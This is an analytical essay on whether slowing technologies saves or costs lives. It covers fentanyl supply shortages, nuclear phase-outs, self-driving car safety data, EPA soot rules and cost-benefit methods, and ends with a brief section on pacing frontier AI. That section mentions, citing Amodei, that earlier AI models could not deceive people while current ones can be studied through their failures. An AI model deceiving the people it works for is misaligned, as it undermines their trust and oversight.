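Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* objects that lower purity doesn't mean dealers are selling fewer pills or bags, and that Reddit users are not typical. Both points are correct, but the first matters little for estimating lives saved, because a user who buys the same amount of powder at 11% purity instead of 25% takes less than half as much fentanyl and is less likely to die.

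This is the reverse of the potency effect, in which smugglers prefer a stronger drug when transport is difficult. When ingredients are scarce, dealers dilute their fentanyl to make it go further. A rule that limits an essential ingredient may therefore work better than one that makes transport riskier, at least until producers find another source.

Donald Burke and Hawre Jalal, who study long-term overdose trends, argue instead that the pandemic temporarily pushed overdose deaths above the steady exponential growth seen since the late 1970s. Deaths would then fall back as conditions returned to normal. The pandemic may also have killed many of the people at highest risk, leaving fewer to die in the following years.

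*US overdose mortality saw first drop below the Jalal-Burke exponential growth curve* (Friedman, Palamar and colleagues, 2026) found that deaths in 2024 were well below the old trend, so the fall was more than a return to that trend. This doesn't rule out the possibility that many high-risk users had died early, which would also push the total below the trend for a time. But neither those early deaths nor the end of the pandemic explains why fentanyl became so much weaker. Scarcer fentanyl probably caused a substantial part of the fall, with the aftermath of the pandemic contributing too. Brookings also examined two policies meant to reduce demand or make drug use less deadly, and judged that neither was likely to have had a substantial effect.

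If the shortage accounts for half of the difference between 110,000 and 72,000, it is preventing about 19,000 deaths a year. This is the strongest recent evidence in favour of restricting supply. Restricting OxyContin had a different result because users had to give up a pill with a known dose, and many moved to something deadlier. Fentanyl was already the deadliest drug in wide use, so most of the alternatives were safer.

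Some earlier shortages were brief. Deaths fell slightly in 2018 after China controlled carfentanil, an even stronger relative of fentanyl, but rose again in 2019. A heroin shortage in Australia in the early 2000s lasted longer and reduced opioid overdose deaths by 60%, although methamphetamine use rose. Filter argues that such disruptions usually end up causing as much harm as they prevent, but it doesn't compare the number of deaths caused and prevented. Reuter told Filter that the Australian shortage had brought substantial benefits.

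Reuter and his colleagues think fentanyl producers may already be finding new sources of ingredients, which could explain why the decline in deaths has slowed. Past controls on ingredients often worked only briefly, according to the University of Maryland's *New Study Finds Global Fentanyl Supply Disruption Linked to Recent Drop*. Vangelov and colleagues want governments to expand treatment while the shortage lasts, so that fewer people are looking for fentanyl if the supply recovers.

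## Did slowing nuclear power and self-driving cars cost lives?

As with restricted drugs, the number of deaths caused by slowing a technology depends on what people use instead. Countries that built fewer nuclear reactors mostly burned more coal and gas, which kill far more people through air pollution, so slowing nuclear power probably caused many deaths. Safety rules were responsible for only part of that slowdown. Early delays to self-driving cars probably caused few deaths because hardly any of the cars were ready, but delays cause more now that some are.

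### Why countries built fewer reactors

New orders for reactors largely stopped in the United States in the late 1970s and in most of Western Europe during the 1980s. Safety rules were one reason, as regulators demanded more equipment and checks, and sometimes changed the requirements for a reactor that was already half built. Builders also caused delays by starting work before finishing the design and by making each plant different from the last. These causes are hard to separate in a plant's accounts because a company that has borrowed $3 billion at 10% interest pays $300 million for each year of delay, whoever is responsible.

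Public opposition could stop a reactor on its own. Austria finished one at Zwentendorf, but voters narrowly rejected opening it in 1978, and it never ran. More often, opponents challenged licences in court or pressed for stricter rules, so their influence appears in the records as regulation. After the 1973 oil crisis, American demand for electricity also grew much more slowly than power companies had expected, and the companies cancelled many reactors before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

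In the Washington Examiner's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* (2026), Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer, who favour lighter regulation of technology, blame "overregulation and excessive lawsuits" for the loss of cheap nuclear power. Both raised costs, but nobody has convincingly measured how much of the slowdown they caused. Comparing countries helps only a little. France built dozens of reactors quickly in the 1970s and 1980s, but a single state-owned power company ordered nearly identical designs, so France's rules may not explain its speed.

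### Deaths per unit of electricity

*Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (Kharecha and Hansen, 2013) used earlier estimates of deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, which is roughly what 100,000 American homes use in a year. The estimates cover accidents and air pollution, from mining the fuel to disposing of the waste. A large reactor produces about 7.9 terawatt-hours a year, and the last column gives the deaths from generating that much electricity with each fuel.

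| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour | Range | Deaths a year for one large reactor's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal, Europe | 28.7 | 7.2–114 | 226 |
| Coal, China | 77 | 19–308 | 607 |
| Natural gas | 2.8 | 0.7–11 | 22 |
| Nuclear | 0.07 | not given | 0.6 |

On these figures, finishing one reactor five years late causes about 1,100 extra deaths if European coal plants fill the gap and about 110 if gas plants do. If wind or hydropower fills it, the delay causes almost none, because their death rates are close to nuclear power's.

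Kharecha and Hansen estimated what would have happened if the world had burned fossil fuels instead of using nuclear power from 1971 to 2009. They assumed coal plants would have replaced the reactors that ran most of the time and gas plants would have replaced the rest, so coal would have supplied about 95% of the replacement power. On that assumption, nuclear power prevented about 1.84 million deaths and caused about 4,900.

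This estimate depends most on which fuel would have replaced nuclear power. If it had all been gas, the same death rates would give only about 180,000 lives saved. Coal is the better guess for the 1970s and 1980s, but a 95% coal share is probably too high for the 2000s, when many countries were building gas plants. Coal's death rate is also uncertain, so the estimate for 2000 to 2009 ranges from 19,000 to 300,000 deaths prevented a year, with a central value of 76,000.

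Benjamin Sovacool and colleagues disputed the paper's assumptions. Kharecha and Hansen, in their *Response to comment on "Prevented mortality and greenhouse gas emissions"* (2013), denied picking the worst estimates for coal or treating nuclear power as the only major alternative to fossil fuels. Their figures leave out deaths from climate change, and including them would favour nuclear power further.

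The number of deaths from nuclear power is disputed too. Most of the estimated 4,900 come from assuming that even a tiny dose of radiation slightly raises the risk of cancer. Kharecha and Hansen think this may greatly overstate the toll, since a United Nations committee could conclusively attribute only 43 deaths to radiation from the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. Other researchers expect Chernobyl to cause thousands of cancer deaths that nobody will be able to trace to it. But even if nuclear power had killed 100,000 people, about 20 times the estimate, it would still have saved lives on net under the central estimates, whether the alternative was coal or gas.

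### Germany and Japan after Fukushima

A sudden shutdown of reactors is easier to study than a gradual decline in building them. In March 2011 a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi power station in Japan. Germany immediately closed almost half of its reactors and decided to close the rest by 2022.

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, used hourly power plant records and machine learning to estimate which plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power. An earlier version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020), estimated 1,100 extra deaths a year, which made up over 70% of a total cost of about $12 billion. The published version lowered the cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, still mostly from air pollution deaths,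 so the estimate of 1,100 may be too high.

Closing the reactors also removed the risk of an accident. To offset 1,100 deaths a year, that risk would have to equal a 10% chance each year of an accident that kills 11,000 people. No reactor accident outside the Soviet Union has killed anywhere near that many. Jarvis and his colleagues conclude that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the danger of an accident to think the closures worthwhile.

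Gawel and Strunz argue in *Why Germany’s decision to phase out nuclear power is smart economics* that replacing both nuclear power and fossil fuels with renewables makes sense in the long term. They may be right, but Germany could have closed its coal plants first. New wind farms could then have replaced coal power, which was killing far more people than nuclear power.

After the Fukushima accident, Japanese power companies shut down all their reactors and burned more imported fuel, which raised electricity prices. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2020) estimated the effect on deaths by comparing regions where prices rose by different amounts. Where prices rose more, people used less electricity, and more of them died in very cold weather.

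For comparison, the evacuation after the accident led to an estimated 1,232 deaths, and radiation was projected to cause 130 deaths eventually. If higher prices had a similar effect across the whole country, they probably killed more people within four years than the accident did. The government was also urging households to save electricity, so prices may not explain all of the fall in heating. But any deaths from the extra air pollution would be in addition to those caused by higher prices.

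The evacuation was also a safety measure, and it apparently killed about nine times as many people as the radiation is expected to. It may still have been the right choice, because the radiation would probably have killed more people if everyone had stayed. But a slower evacuation, with better care for hospital patients, might have saved lives.

Both studies cover reactors that were already built, where the case for nuclear power is easiest to make because the construction money is already spent. Before building a new reactor, a government has to compare it with other uses of the money. Fitting better filters to coal plants, for example, might save more lives for the same amount.

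### Accidents, waste and weapons

The low death rate for nuclear power comes mostly from reactors built under strict rules, so we can't use it to estimate how many people would have died under looser ones. At Three Mile Island, a strong containment building, which the Chernobyl reactor lacked, kept most of the radioactive material inside.

An accident can also lead governments to close reactors that were working safely, as Germany did after Fukushima. If the estimate of 1,100 extra deaths a year is about right, the closures killed more people within two years than the accident did. A safety rule that prevented the accident would have prevented those deaths too. Critics who count only the reactors that regulation stopped leave out this benefit, which could be large.

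Nuclear waste stays dangerous for thousands of years, but it takes up little space, and few people are known to have died from spent reactor fuel. The risk to people in the distant future would have to be very large to outweigh the deaths from coal.

A more serious objection is that civilian nuclear power may help spread nuclear weapons. Kharecha and Hansen left this risk out because they thought it too uncertain to measure. If a nuclear war would kill 100 million people, and four decades of civilian nuclear power had raised the chance of one by two percentage points, that would add two million expected deaths, more than the 1.84 million lives saved. In their estimate that assumes gas would have replaced nuclear power, an increase of about 0.2 points would cancel the lives saved.

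The worry that civilian nuclear technology helps spread nuclear weapons has some basis. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. But most countries with nuclear weapons built them through military programmes, and Germany's reactors probably added very little to the danger. The worry is a much better reason to control exports of nuclear technology than to close power stations in countries like Germany.

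### When is a self-driving car safe enough?

The alternative to a self-driving car is usually a car with a human driver, and human drivers kill tens of thousands of Americans a year. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a computer model for deciding how safe self-driving cars should be before companies may sell them. It compares releasing the cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

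Releasing self-driving cars early saved more lives than waiting in nearly all the scenarios tested over 15 years, and in all of them over 30 years, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. Kalra told Transport Topics in *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says* that early release could save as many as half a million more lives.

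Self-driving cars that are only 10% safer than human drivers save few lives at first, so most of the gain has to come later. Suppose 35,000 people a year would die if humans did all the driving, and self-driving cars take over another 2% of all driving each year after release. If companies release them now at 10% safer, the cars save 70 lives in the first year. If they have improved to 90% safer by year 20, when they do 40% of the driving, they save 12,600 lives that year. If companies instead wait ten years and release cars that are 90% safer, the cars do 20% of the driving in year 20 and save 6,300 lives that year.

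This assumes that self-driving cars sell at the same pace whenever companies release them, but people might buy much safer cars more quickly. If the later cars took over another 4% of driving each year, they would catch up by year 20, although early release would still have saved more lives in total. It also assumes that the public will tolerate the deaths early cars cause. If a few terrible crashes led governments to ban the cars for a decade, early release could be worse than waiting. Kalra and Groves make a good case against waiting for near-perfection, but it works only if the first cars are safer than human drivers and the public accepts them.

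### Waymo's crash record

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. It reports that by the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five of those cities. It compares the cars' crashes, regardless of fault, with those expected from human drivers over the same distance.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
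| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag inflates | about 437 | about 80 | 82% fewer |

The figures for human drivers come from police records of passenger-car crashes on similar roads, excluding freeways. Waymo adjusts them to reflect where in each city its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes, because about 32% of them are not reported to the police, but it doesn't do this for crashes that cause serious injuries or set off airbags.

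Those figures come from Waymo itself, so outside checks matter. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is one such check, done for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Companies must report even trivial bumps involving self-driving cars, so the researchers read each description and counted only the crashes where they judged that a reasonable person would have called the police. They found 64 over about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas, and its injury crash rate was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure.

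The results varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, based on just two crashes. All these rates rely on mileage figures supplied by Waymo.

Nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes had nobody inside to get hurt, which reduces injuries. If empty cars add to traffic, though, they could cause crashes that wouldn't otherwise have happened. The roads may not have matched well either, since almost half of Waymo's crashes were on streets with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. The human average also includes drivers who are drunk or looking at their phones, so Waymo might have a smaller advantage over a careful driver.

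There is less evidence about deaths. About six vehicles would have been in fatal crashes over 271 million miles at the rate Teoh and colleagues found for human drivers, so one or two crashes either way would change the comparison a lot. A simple count also may not show who was at fault. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) describes a Dallas crash in which another car hit a man and sent him into a Waymo in the opposite lane.

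Software can also fail in ways that people rarely do. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its taxis had driven past stopped school buses. In November 2026 the federal road safety agency began investigating whether the fix had worked (Chen, 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). Most of the reported incidents came after Waymo said the fix was in place, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, though Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions. The same fault can be in thousands of taxis, so it can endanger many more children than one driver who ignores a school bus.

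Even so, two quite different methods give similar results, and both show a safety gap too large for these weaknesses to explain. Waymo's cars are very probably much safer than the average human driver on the city streets where they operate.

### What Congress could have changed in 2017

Frazier and Thierer argue that many people died because Congress failed to pass two self-driving car bills in 2017. They point out that more than 278,000 people died on American roads from 2018 to 2024. They accept that the bills would not have prevented all those deaths, but they don't estimate how many would have been prevented.

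Transport Topics reported that a Senate committee had backed a bill allowing 80,000 self-driving cars on the road. For a rough estimate, suppose all 80,000 had been running from the start of 2018, each driving 50,000 miles a year, which is a lot even for a taxi. Together they would have driven four billion of the roughly 3.2 trillion miles Americans drive each year. Human drivers would have killed about 50 people over that distance. If the cars were 90% safer, they would have saved about 45 lives a year, or some 315 over seven years. The limit applied to each manufacturer, so the fleet could have been larger, but even ten times as many cars would have prevented only about 1% of road deaths.

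That estimate is generous because nobody had 80,000 safe self-driving cars to sell. The bills would have let companies sell more cars that didn't meet federal standards written for human drivers, such as cars without steering wheels. Waymo's cars had steering wheels, and Arizona already allowed them on its roads. Yet Waymo drove only 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020 and 70,000 in San Francisco in 2022. The pandemic interrupted its service, but the main obstacle was probably the technology.

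In 2017, nobody could have shown that the cars were safer either. Americans suffer about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive around 240 million miles without a single death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was lower. Waymo reached that distance only in 2026. A federal law might have brought in more investment and produced the evidence sooner, but this seems unlikely to have saved a large share of the 278,000.

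Frazier and Thierer have a better case about delays from now on, because a city that keeps self-driving cars out today gives up a safety benefit that barely existed in 2017. If cars as safe as Waymo's did a tenth of American driving, and were as good on rural roads as in cities, they would save about 3,500 lives a year.

### Cruise and the cost of failing early

Cruise, owned by General Motors, quickly expanded its driverless taxi service in San Francisco. In October 2023 a human-driven car hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which dragged her along the road. California suspended the company's permits, saying that Cruise had misrepresented how safe its cars were, and Cruise stopped all driverless operations that month. General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024.

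Five years earlier, an Uber test car had killed a pedestrian in Arizona despite having a safety driver on board. Teoh and colleagues write that these two crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down both companies' programmes. They count 41 driverless Cruise crashes that were, or may have been, serious enough for a police report. They could not calculate a crash rate because Cruise released too little information about its mileage.

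Cruise's failure affected other self-driving companies less than Fukushima affected other nuclear plants. Waymo kept its permits and drove about 40 million driverless miles in 2024, far more than the year before. It had also expanded gradually, which limited how many people a fault could hurt while the company gathered evidence on safety. The Cruise case therefore supports caution with each new system, but not holding back every company when one fails.

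### What people could have known at the time

In 2017 nobody knew that Waymo would succeed and that Uber and Cruise would fail. A law that put more self-driving cars on the road would have helped all three companies. People who now count the lives Waymo could have saved are judging the decision not to pass such a law by the company that succeeded.

Regulators in the 1970s had a similar problem with nuclear power. They had only a short record of how reactors behaved, and an accident might have been far worse than any that has happened since. They also knew less about the harm from coal, because large studies didn't show until the 1990s how many people die from breathing ordinary levels of fine soot over many years. Regulators who didn't know coal was so deadly had much less reason to speed up nuclear power.

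Germany's government had no such excuse in 2011, because it had decades of experience with its own reactors and researchers had already published the coal death rates that Kharecha and Hansen later used.

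## When is such a trade-off judged worth making?

Governments usually have to decide on a rule before anyone knows how many lives it will save on net. Cost-benefit analysts put a monetary value on those lives and compare it with the rule's cost. Some economists also count the deaths a rule may cause by making people poorer. Supporters of precaution would act against a serious danger before there is proof, while the theory of option value helps identify when waiting for more evidence is worthwhile.

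The American limit on soot, or PM2.5 (particles less than 2.5 micrometres across), is a good test of these ideas because researchers have studied its effects closely. These particles are the main reason coal power is so deadly. In 2024 the EPA lowered the annual limit from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre of air. Robinson, in *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution*, reports that the agency expected the new limit to cost about $590 million in 2032, prevent 2,000 or more deaths that year, and produce benefits worth over $22 billion. The EPA's highest estimate was 4,500 deaths prevented.

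The Trump administration asked a federal appeals court to throw out the soot limit, partly because the EPA had not considered the cost to businesses. Daly (2026) reports in *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule restricting deadly soot* that the court refused in June, so the limit stays in force for now.

### Comparing lives with money

To analyse a soot limit, the EPA has traditionally estimated how far emissions will fall, how much less soot people will breathe and how many fewer people will die. It then multiplies the number of deaths prevented by the value of a statistical life and subtracts the costs. The US Department of Transportation sets that value at $14.2 million, which makes preventing 2,000 deaths worth $28.4 billion, about 48 times the cost of the limit. Preventing 42 deaths a year would be enough to justify it.

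Analysts also compare stricter and looser versions of a rule. A limit of 8 micrograms would save more people than a limit of 9, but if saving each additional life cost more than $14.2 million, they would recommend the limit of 9.

This method works best for small risks. *Pricing Lives for Corporate and Governmental Risk Decisions* gives the example of people who would each pay $900 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying. At the same rate, each would have to pay $4.5 million to remove a 50% chance of dying, and few people have that much. The figure is therefore much better for assessing a risk like soot than a danger that could kill a large part of the population.

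Analysts also discount the future, giving a benefit less weight the later it arrives. At 7% a year, a death prevented in 30 years counts for about 13% of one prevented today. At 3% it counts for 41%, and at 2% for 55%. In 2023 the Biden administration lowered the standard rate to 2% when it revised Circular A-4, the federal guidance on cost-benefit analysis. The revision applied to newly proposed rules from March 2024, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. In February 2025 the Trump administration restored the 2003 version, with rates of 3% and 7%. The change makes little difference for soot, where most of the benefit comes within a few years, but matters much more for rules against dangers that are slow to cause harm.

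President Trump's order, published in the Federal Register (2025), also required agencies to pick at least ten old rules to repeal for each new one. The total cost of the year's new rules, minus the savings from repeals, had to be "significantly less than zero". This budget doesn't count benefits, so the soot limit would appear only as a cost of $590 million, and repealing it as an equal saving.

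Another of Trump's orders extended White House review to agencies that had been independent, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, according to the Office of Management and Budget's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025). But in October 2025 OIRA loosened its review of repeals. It cut the review time from 90 days to 28 and let agencies count some benefits of repeal, such as greater private freedom, without measuring them. Stuart Shapiro, a former OIRA analyst, argues in The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025) that this amounts to ignoring any analysis that shows a repeal to be costly. That slightly overstates the change, because the Eno Center for Transportation's *Implementing the Deregulatory Agenda* reports that OIRA also told agencies to use numbers where they could.

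In January 2026, the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing soot and ozone. The EPA (2026) explained in its analysis of a rule on gas turbines that its single best estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision". It was especially unsure about the benefits of cleaning air that already met the legal limits. It still estimated that the rule would save companies $34 million to $87 million over eight years, at a 3% discount rate, but reported the pollution only in tons.

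Resources for the Future, a research institute for environmental economics, replies in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* that the EPA had published ranges alongside its best estimates for decades. Expert panels had repeatedly supported the assumption that soot has no safe level. The costs are uncertain too, but the EPA continued to report them in dollars. The agency is right that a single figure can mislead people. But the soot limit would be worth the cost even if the agency's old estimate of deaths were more than 40 times too high, so uncertainty is a poor reason to leave the deaths out.

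Omissions and assumptions like these can reverse the conclusion. The EPA projected that scrapping vehicle emissions standards would bring net benefits. Knowledge at Wharton's *The True Cost of Scrapping Vehicle Emissions Standards* (2026) describes an analysis that found a net loss of $670 billion after correcting the agency's assumptions and accounting errors. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimates that repealing both vehicle and power plant standards would cause about $780 billion in harm from dirtier air, in addition to climate harm.

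### Can the expense itself kill people?

People who lose income may spend less on medical care, safer cars or better housing, and some may die as a result. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky called this idea "richer is safer". In 1990 the decision scientist Ralph Keeney estimated that every $7.25 million of cost in 1980 dollars (about $21 million in 2015 dollars) leads to one death.

Keeney relied on the fact that poorer people die younger. But illness also makes people poorer, and a bad education can lead to both low pay and poor health, so his method probably blamed lost income for too many deaths. Broughel and Viscusi (2017), in *Death by Regulation*, started instead from the value of a statistical life, then $9.4 million, and estimated that people spend about ten cents of each extra dollar on health. If a rule costs people $94 million, they will spend about $9.4 million less on health,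 which is roughly what they would pay to prevent one death. In general:

*Cost that leads to one death = value of a statistical life ÷ share of an extra dollar that people spend on health*

Their estimates of that share ran from 7.6 to 12.5 cents per dollar, which gave $75 million to $123 million per death. *The Mortality Cost of Expenditures* (Broughel and Viscusi, 2021) updated the range to $83.1 million to $133.8 million, with a midpoint of $108.5 million. The usual rule of thumb, one death for every $100 million, is close to that midpoint. With today's value of a statistical life, $14.2 million, the figure would be about $140 million.

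If every $108.5 million in costs leads to one death, the soot limit's $590 million cost would cause about five deaths in 2032, while the limit would prevent at least 2,000. Even Keeney's figure would give about 28 deaths. Some policies do much worse. Broughel and Viscusi cite a rough estimate that a 2017 order restricting refugees, meant to prevent terrorism, cost $525.5 million per life saved. At one death per $108.5 million, the order would cause about five deaths for each one it prevented.

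The evidence that extra money keeps people alive is mixed. One study of Swedish lottery players found that winning lowered their chance of dying, but another found no effect on adult deaths. When American pension law gave higher payments to people born before 1917 than to those born just afterwards, the group with higher payments had the higher death rate. Broughel and Viscusi reply that income probably matters most in childhood and takes many years to affect health, so studies of older adults would miss much of the effect. That is plausible, but it means the size of the effect depends mainly on their theory.

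The money spent on meeting the soot limit also pays the workers who make and install filters, although they could have been producing something else. Compliance work can be dangerous too. Viscusi and Zeckhauser point out that cleaning up one toxic waste site may take thousands of hours of labour with heavy machinery.

The number of deaths caused by a rule's costs also depends on who pays them. A 1996 study estimated that causing one death takes about twice as much lost income among the richest fifth of Americans as among the poorest fifth. A rule that raises heating bills therefore probably causes more deaths than one that costs shareholders the same amount.

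This test would rarely change a decision. A rule that costs more than $108.5 million per life saved already fails an ordinary cost-benefit test, which values a life at $14.2 million, unless the rule has other large benefits. The test is most useful where regulators are not allowed to weigh costs against benefits. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that the EPA may not consider costs when it sets limits such as the one on soot, but the agency could still ask whether a limit would kill more people than it saved.

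In 1992, White House officials held up a workplace rule on air contaminants because its cost might lower incomes and so increase deaths. Congress called two of their analysts to testify, and government auditors objected that nobody had shown that lower income causes more deaths.

### Acting before there is proof

Both of these tests need numbers, which may not be available in time. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Stronger versions of the precautionary principle require anyone introducing something new to first prove it is safe, as drug companies must.

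The history of soot supports the milder version, because many people died while governments waited for the large studies of the 1990s. Companies also have little reason to look for evidence against their own products, and may do better by not looking if regulators can act only once they have proof of harm.

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), Wildavsky argued that people become safer mainly by trying things, making mistakes and correcting them. He called the demand for safety in advance "trial without error" and thought it self-defeating, because people can't discover all the ways a new thing fails without using it. A society that forbids risky trials also has less wealth and knowledge to deal with unexpected dangers. Waymo's record supports his argument, since the company needed many millions of miles on public roads to show that its cars were safer than human drivers. But trial and error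 works only when people notice their mistakes quickly and can survive them, and people took decades to notice the harm from soot.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who later ran OIRA, made a simpler objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005), which is that strong precaution, taken literally, forbids every option, including doing nothing. It forbids building a new reactor because the reactor might melt down, but it also forbids not building it because a coal plant may then keep running and kill people. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give an answer only because people notice one danger and overlook the other. Strong precaution would also forbid both all soot, since no level is known to be safe, and the power cuts needed to eliminate it.

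Sunstein kept a narrower principle for catastrophes whose likelihood nobody can estimate. He would put extra weight on avoiding the worst outcome, as long as the precaution is not too expensive and doesn't create a comparable danger. This is more useful than the general principle, but people still have to agree on which catastrophes are realistic enough to count.

### When is it worth waiting to learn more?

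In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher used the choice of whether to develop a natural area to show why irreversible decisions deserve extra caution. If a government leaves a valley alone this year, it can still build a dam there next year, but it can't restore the valley after flooding it. Waiting therefore has a value of its own, which economists call option value, when people expect to learn something useful in the meantime.

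Suppose a new pesticide would save 100 lives this year and 100 next year by killing mosquitoes. There is a 20% chance that it is toxic to people, in which case it would still save 100 lives this year, but next year it would kill 600 more people than it saved. Nobody can remove it from the soil once it is released. A one-year study would show whether it is toxic.

| Decision | Net lives saved this year | Average next year | Total |
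|---|---|---|---|
| Release it now | 100 | −40 | 60 |
| Wait for the study | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Wait without a study | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release it now, if it were possible to withdraw it after the study | 100 | 80 | 180 |

Releasing the pesticide now saves 60 lives on average, which is better than a permanent ban. Waiting for the study is better still, because the government fails to save 100 people this year but avoids an average of 120 deaths next year. If the chance of toxicity were below one in six, the government should release the pesticide immediately.

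Without a study, the government would know no more next year than it does now. Releasing the pesticide then would lose 40 lives on average, so the government would never release it, and waiting would achieve nothing. The option value of 80 lives comes entirely from the study. If the government could withdraw the pesticide in time, the best choice by far would be to release it now and study it while people benefit.

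Delay can also do irreversible harm, because people may die during the wait. Postponing the soot limit for a year at 2032 levels would save about $590 million, but 2,000 or more people would die if the EPA's estimate is right. A later government could relax the limit if the estimate proved wrong, though companies wouldn't recover what they had spent on filters. Irreversibility therefore favours keeping the limit while research continues.

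### What the totals leave out

The value of a statistical life is a price for small risks of death, not for people. Some people object to putting any price on life, and *The $6.1 Million Question* includes slavery among the older practices that did so. Even an accurate total of lives and money also leaves out things that people reasonably care about.

Whether the trade-off is judged worth making depends partly on consent. A patient with a fatal cancer can choose to try an unproven drug, but pedestrians have no say in whether they share the road with an unproven car. Regulators can reasonably be stricter about dangers to bystanders than about dangers people accept for themselves, even if both would kill the same number of people.

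The judgment also depends on who bears the cost. A rule passes a cost-benefit test if the winners gain more than the losers lose, even if nobody compensates the losers. San Francisco's tenants as a group roughly broke even under rent control because large gains for some offset equally large losses for others.

People also care more about victims they can identify. They will spend a fortune to rescue one trapped child, but much less on a safety measure that would save several children nobody can name. This can make regulators too cautious, as Tabarrok argued about medicines, because the patients who die waiting for a drug are often anonymous, although AIDS activists made some of them visible. It can also make regulators too lax about hazards such as soot, whose victims are just as anonymous. Counting lives is useful because it gives anonymous victims the same weight as identifiable ones.

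Many people think it is worse to cause a death than to fail to prevent one. They might reject an airbag that kills a few children even if it saves more people. This distinction gives governments a good reason to work harder to reduce the deaths their rules cause. It helps less in deciding whether to block a product. An official who stops a company from selling a good drug to a willing patient is doing more than failing to help, because the patient would otherwise have got the drug.

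### Conditions that favour slowing down

A rule that slows an activity is most likely to be worth its side effects when it targets a large, measurable harm. People should have few dangerous substitutes and little room to move the activity elsewhere, and officials have to be able to enforce the rule. It also helps if the side effects don't grow over time, if people make good use of the time gained, and if the government can easily reverse the rule.

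| Condition | Speed limits | Rent control | Medicine trials | OxyContin change | Nuclear safety rules | Self-driving car limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, measurable target harm | Road deaths | Large, rarely measured in deaths | Varies by drug | Overdose deaths | Rare accidents, hard to estimate | Few deaths so far |
| Few dangerous substitutes | Mostly | Costlier uncontrolled homes | Older drugs or none | No, heroin | No, coal and gas | No, human drivers |
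| Little displacement | Probably | No, newcomers pay more | Mostly | No, illegal market grew | Some imported power | Companies can change states |
| Enforceable | Partly | Mostly, with loopholes | Yes | Yes, one maker | Yes, few sites | Yes, few companies |
| Costs don't grow | Fairly steady | No, rentals disappear | New cost with each drug | No, fentanyl arrived | Depends on the replacement fuel | No, cars improve |
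| Time gained is useful | Not needed | Only if cities build | Yes, if trials inform doctors | Little treatment added | Yes, if designs improve | Yes, if testing continues |
| Easy to reverse | Yes | Lost rentals rarely return | Yes, approve later | No, users had switched | No, closed plants rarely reopen | Mostly |

Failing one criterion can outweigh meeting several others. The OxyContin reformulation targeted a large harm and was easy to enforce, but it probably increased deaths in the long run because so many users could switch to heroin.

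A speed limit can prevent deaths every day even if nobody learns anything from it, but a waiting period for a new product only postpones the danger unless someone uses the time to reduce it.

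## What would pacing AI restrict?

Pacing means limiting how fast frontier models (the most capable AI models) improve, without stopping progress. Most of the 2026 proposals would restrict what AI companies do in their laboratories, especially using AI to build better AI. People could keep using the models already on sale. So far the limits are voluntary, and the best-known one, a waiting period, would probably delay the most powerful systems by months rather than years.

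### How pacing differs from the 2023 pause

In 2023 the non-profit Future of Life Institute called for a six-month halt to AI development, to allow time for safety guardrails. Elon Musk backed the call, but Dawn (2026) reports that it had little success.

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have done much with the time. The models of that year couldn't act coherently on their own or deceive people in any significant way. He compares using them to study those dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models are capable enough for researchers to learn a lot from their failures, so he believes that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. The argument for waiting for a drug trial is the same, and both depend on people using the time well.

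For Amodei, pacing means that companies keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators confirm it. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines pacing more broadly, as moderating when AIs above a given capability level arrive in one country or worldwide. A temporary pause fits that definition and is the first option the group lists. Supporters of pacing can therefore disagree about whether companies should stop training.

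### From a letter to a speed limit

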